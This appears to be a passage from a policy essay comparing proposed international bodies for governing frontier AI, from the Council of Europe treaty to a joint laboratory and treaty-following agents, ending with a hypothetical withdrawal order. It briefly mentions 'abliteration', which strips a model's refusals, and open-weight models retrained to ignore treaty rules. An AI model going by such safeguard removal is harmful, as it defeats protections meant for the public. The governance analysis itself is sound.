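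Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and its chief executive argues that the same tools could stop millions of attacks. Another expert quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can.

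Delay is less useful when nothing like a security update can fix the problem. If an open-weight model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, better safeguards on newer hosted models would not help. Governments would have to use the delay to tighten control of the ingredients, and a body that binds only AI developers cannot do that.

The reply also depends on the bound developers staying ahead. Rules about safeguards and customer checks probably have little effect on their lead. A limit on how capable their models may become would shrink that lead unless it also applied to the outsiders who are catching up.

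## Proposed international AI bodies and how far each would reach

An international body could hold every country to the same limit, including those whose companies are catching up, but only if their governments joined. Governments have signed one treaty on AI and several declarations, and researchers have drafted agreements that would go much further. These proposals differ mainly in what the body could do to a member that ignored it, and in whether any of its rules would apply to people who use models.

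### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. According to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 20 states and the EU had signed by 23 October 2026, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it by then. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

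The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) binds governments much more firmly than companies. It applies in full to public authorities and to private firms that act on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, a state only has to "address risks and impacts", and it declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. A committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted every member state to choose full application.

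The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors through the AI Act. Inside the EU, the treaty therefore reaches roughly as far as the Act, and a person who uses a chatbot privately has no duties under either.

The treaty lets states exempt AI activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could probably train a dangerous model without coming under the treaty until it released the model or began such tests.

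Each member must report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically. A Conference of the Parties, made up of members' representatives, discusses problems, recommends how to interpret the treaty and helps to settle disputes amicably. It cannot fine a member or suspend its trade. It can restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the Council's basic principles, but this penalty does not depend on whether the state followed the rules on AI.

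The treaty requires members to let people complain to a national authority and to provide remedies when AI leads to human rights violations. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm could therefore help enforce the rule against the state, much as Van Gend en Loos did. But the remedy depends on national law, and the treaty would do little to stop someone from using AI to commit fraud.

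### From the September call to the Manchester Compact

In September 2026 a group of governments proposed a body that would focus more closely on dangerous models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

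Finland published the call on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the number of countries had reached 21 when the Dutch government published it the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, the institution would have no authority in the countries where most of the leading developers work. It would probably learn that a model had crossed a threshold only if the developer or another government chose to report it.

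Even when every country takes part, a power to convene states is weak, as ICAO's was after Belarus diverted the Ryanair flight. A meeting might still be useful if governments had agreed beforehand what each would do when a model crossed the threshold, but the call leaves that agreement to later negotiations.

Three of the absent powers, the UK, France and Japan, signed a different text on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. The declaration contains no sanctions. The companies promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise means little in a country without such standards.

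Developers also committed to being able to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use, which excludes any copy that someone else has downloaded. For open-weight models, they only acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face's signature could have mattered here, but the text does not commit it to removing any models from its website.

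The United States has opposed new institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the G20, a group of large economies, at its December summit in Miami not to set up AI oversight bodies. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards.

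Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check the developers, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Only the last deals directly with users. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), but developers can do this only with hosted models.

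The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either can block a text, and its agreements are not legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK will seek international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law. This could spare companies conflicting national rules, but Britain may then win agreement to the Compact and have no statute to implement it.

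### Certifying countries and limiting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met an agreed standard. Those regulators would supervise companies. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Enforcement by exclusion requires a benefit to withhold, which in this proposal is trade in these goods and chips.

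Aviation has a similar arrangement. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO's safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. ICAO had no such penalty, but the United States could impose one by limiting access to its large market. This gave airlines that had done nothing wrong a reason to press their government for better oversight. The same arrangement would work badly if the uncertified country were the United States, since few members could afford to stop trading with it.

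Tracing AI through a supply chain would be much harder than identifying a Mexican aircraft. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Members would have to rely on exporters' declarations and audit some of them, which would suit large manufacturers with good records better than small firms.

If the declarations were reliable enough, though, the design would reach some users who were not themselves bound. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to certified countries would avoid uncertified models for commercial reasons. Private individuals export nothing, so this pressure would not affect them. Military AI also falls outside the proposal.

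Certification could repeat the main weakness of the money-laundering lists, which got governments to pass laws that banks then applied badly. Assessors could guard against this by testing each country's AI services with forbidden requests, as well as reading the country's laws.

### A treaty that reaches researchers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses human abilities until it could be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips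 would have to place it under monitoring.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 16 chips would take

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ban. But if training methods improve sixfold a year, a run of 2.8 × 10^22 operations would achieve the same result two years later, and the 16 chips could finish it in about 50 days. Sixteen chips are also far below the enforcement breaking point for satellites, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory.

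The draft therefore restricts research as well. Each member would have to outlaw work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A university researcher who published a much more efficient training method could face prosecution at home, as a chemist can under national laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would reach individuals indirectly, and only in countries that pass and enforce such laws. The list of banned research would also need frequent changes, and members of the chemical treaty have been slow to put similar changes into national law.

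Penalties in the draft start with measures such as trade restrictions and could escalate to sabotage or armed force against a project that would otherwise go ahead. Those threats might work against a small country. Between the United States and China, a more believable penalty is that if one side cheats, the other will resume its own training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective.

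### Checking research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on large data centres because an important idea may begin with a few people and a small experiment. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

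Scher and colleagues propose combining several sources of evidence, including intelligence gathering and protected whistleblowers, so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. For example, an inspector may not understand an unfamiliar experiment, but a researcher's colleague who does can report it, and computing records can help confirm the report. A researcher who works alone and in secret would probably still escape detection. The system is better suited to organised projects, which are also more likely to produce a leading model.

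Developments in 2026 may make such checks a little easier. Byrne's transcript quotes a letter in which AISI told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. An AI agent that designs and runs an experiment can leave a record of every step on the company's computers, unlike a conversation between two scientists. Inspectors would need access to those records and enough expertise, or AI tools of their own, to recognise forbidden work among a lot of ordinary engineering.

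Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, where they could examine research before it became a finished model, which an outside tester cannot do. Their independence would depend on who paid them and who decided what they could publish. Byrne, an MP, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety. A company may have good reasons to protect its security and trade secrets, but a verifier could send the full evidence to a government or treaty body and publish a shorter version. Otherwise the company controls what other members learn about its compliance.

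### Leaving an agreement

A member that dislikes the rules can also leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause with three months' notice. North Korea built much of its nuclear programme while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

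For AI, a three-month notice period for withdrawal may be too short. A large training run can take about 90 days, so a state that started one on the day it gave notice could finish just as its obligations ended. The run would break the agreement, but the other states would have little time to find out and respond.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its AI chips during that time. This would stop a state from building up a large stock of chips as a trusted member and then using them freely. But a state that leaves in order to train a forbidden model has the least reason to surrender the chips it needs. Members would be safer if they arranged the penalty in advance, for example by using chips that stop working unless other members renew their permission. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms, because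 foreign rivals could then switch off their data centres.

### A joint laboratory

Governments could avoid some of these problems by developing the most advanced AI together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a highly secure laboratory for developing advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly and ban such work everywhere else.

The laboratory could enforce rules on its own models directly, because the body that made the rules would also run the computers. A user it refused would find no equally capable rival, which meets Kraakman's condition about market alternatives. All of this depends on the ban, which members would have to enforce on their own companies and somehow extend to non-member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside how to enforce the ban and whether governments would accept it.

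*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) draws on the consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Voting power followed each member's investment, and the United States began with about 61%, which made the venture attractive to a country that could have gone ahead alone. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up international systems that might harm it economically. But in 1984 the US government decided to allow private competitors, and one of them, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. The strongest member of a joint AI laboratory might similarly come to prefer its own companies.

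The laboratory's host country would have extra leverage because it controls the electricity supply and the police outside the site. If it left the agreement, it could keep the computers and the models on them. Members could make a seizure less useful by dividing the work and the encryption keys among several countries, though this would slow research.

### Putting the treaty into the agent

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building the obligation into AI agents. States would write treaties for the agents to follow, and an agent would carry out its user's instructions unless doing so would breach the treaty. The user would not have to join the treaty or even know about it. Such an agent could refuse even a request made privately at home.

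Most existing treaties would work poorly as instructions for AI agents because they address states. An agent told to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention might correctly conclude that its user, a private chemist, cannot breach it. A treaty for agents would have to describe the forbidden conduct and specify whose interpretation the agent should follow when governments disagree. Users could also hide relevant facts. An agent that orders three harmless chemicals cannot detect that its user has bought the fourth ingredient of a weapon elsewhere.

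This design could avoid waiting for slow parliaments, because developers could update every agent they host within days of the treaty body changing its list of prohibitions. But people would then be subject to a rule that their own parliament had never debated. One compromise is the procedure that the International Maritime Organization uses for technical amendments, which take effect after a fixed period unless enough governments object. This procedure would not solve the problem of open-weight agents, since their owners could train them to ignore the treaty.

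The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Whom it binds | Who carries out decisions | Sanction | What reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | States that ratify, once it takes effect | National authorities | None beyond review and recommendations | National law and a right to complain |
| Body proposed in the September call | Nobody yet | Not settled | None proposed | Safeguards that developers adopt |
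| Paris Declaration | Nobody legally | Governments and companies that signed | None | Safeguards on models that developers control |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not settled | None proposed | Limits on who gets access |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Member states | National regulators | Loss of trade | National rules and pressure on exporters |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Member states | National authorities, with international checks | Trade penalties, then possibly force | Criminal law for researchers and limits on new models |
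| Joint laboratory | Member states | The laboratory, and states that ban its rivals | Not specified | The laboratory's own safeguards |
| Treaty-following AI | States, and developers through national law | Developers, through their agents | Depends on the treaty | The agent's refusal |

### A hypothetical order to withdraw a capability

Suppose a treaty body finds that a model called Alder can break into water utilities' control systems for a user with no hacking skill. The body's members have promised to carry out its orders through national law, and it gives them 30 days to withdraw this capability. Alder's developer runs the model on its own computers in country A, and a local company runs a licensed copy in country B. A different developer has published the weights of a model with the same ability. A laboratory in country C, which never joined the treaty, sells access to another such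 model. Each part of this hypothetical case resembles an existing arrangement.

Country A has a law and a working regulator, which can fine the developer or take Alder off the market. The developer also wants to avoid blame for an attack. It can start screening out dangerous requests within days, and the filter will apply to everyone who uses its service, including people in other countries. Training the ability out of the model would take longer and might not work. Security staff at water utilities need some of the same help, so the developer will have to verify them and give them separate access. The treaty body should send its own testers to the live service, because neither the developer nor country A has much reason to report that the filter misses dangerous requests.

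Country B supports the order, but its bill is stalled in parliament and its regulator cannot yet compel the local company to act. The developer in A may be able to act sooner. If the licence lets the developer demand changes or end the contract, A's regulator can order it to do so. The local company could keep using its copy, but it would risk a lawsuit and lose access to the developer's next model.

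The treaty body can send legal drafters if B is short of them. If B is stalling because its company is gaining customers, the other members will have to threaten B with a larger loss, such as the loss of its chip supply or, under Trager and colleagues' design, its certificate.

B's delay does more harm once A has complied. Suppose 1,000 people a month want help with an attack, of whom 600 use the service in A, 200 use the one in B, 150 use the open-weight model and 50 go to C. If a filter stops 95% of such users on any service that adopts it, compliance by B alone would stop 190 people. But if A complied first, its service would turn away 570 people, and 300 of them might move to the service in B. B would then have 500 such users, and the treaty body could stop 475 of them by getting B to comply. That gain disappears if the people B refuses move to the open-weight model.

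Nobody can withdraw that model, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them. Members can order the developer to take down the official copy, websites to delete other copies, and cloud companies to stop running it for customers. Most of these firms will obey because they have assets that a court can seize. But the police may find an offender with a downloaded copy only after an attack, so members should also use the 30 days to protect the utilities by repairing the vulnerable controllers or disconnecting them from the internet. An AI treaty that binds only developers gives the body no power to order this, so it would have to ask governments to do it under other laws.

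In country C, only the national government can give the laboratory an order, and it has not joined the treaty. If the laboratory rents computers in a member state, that state can cut it off within hours. Members can also refuse to sell it chips or bar it from selling to their citizens. These measures will have little effect if the laboratory uses domestic chips and serves domestic customers. Force would be reckless if C had nuclear weapons. Members may do better by showing C's government that its water utilities are vulnerable to the same attack. The government could then restrain the laboratory to protect itself, without joining the treaty.
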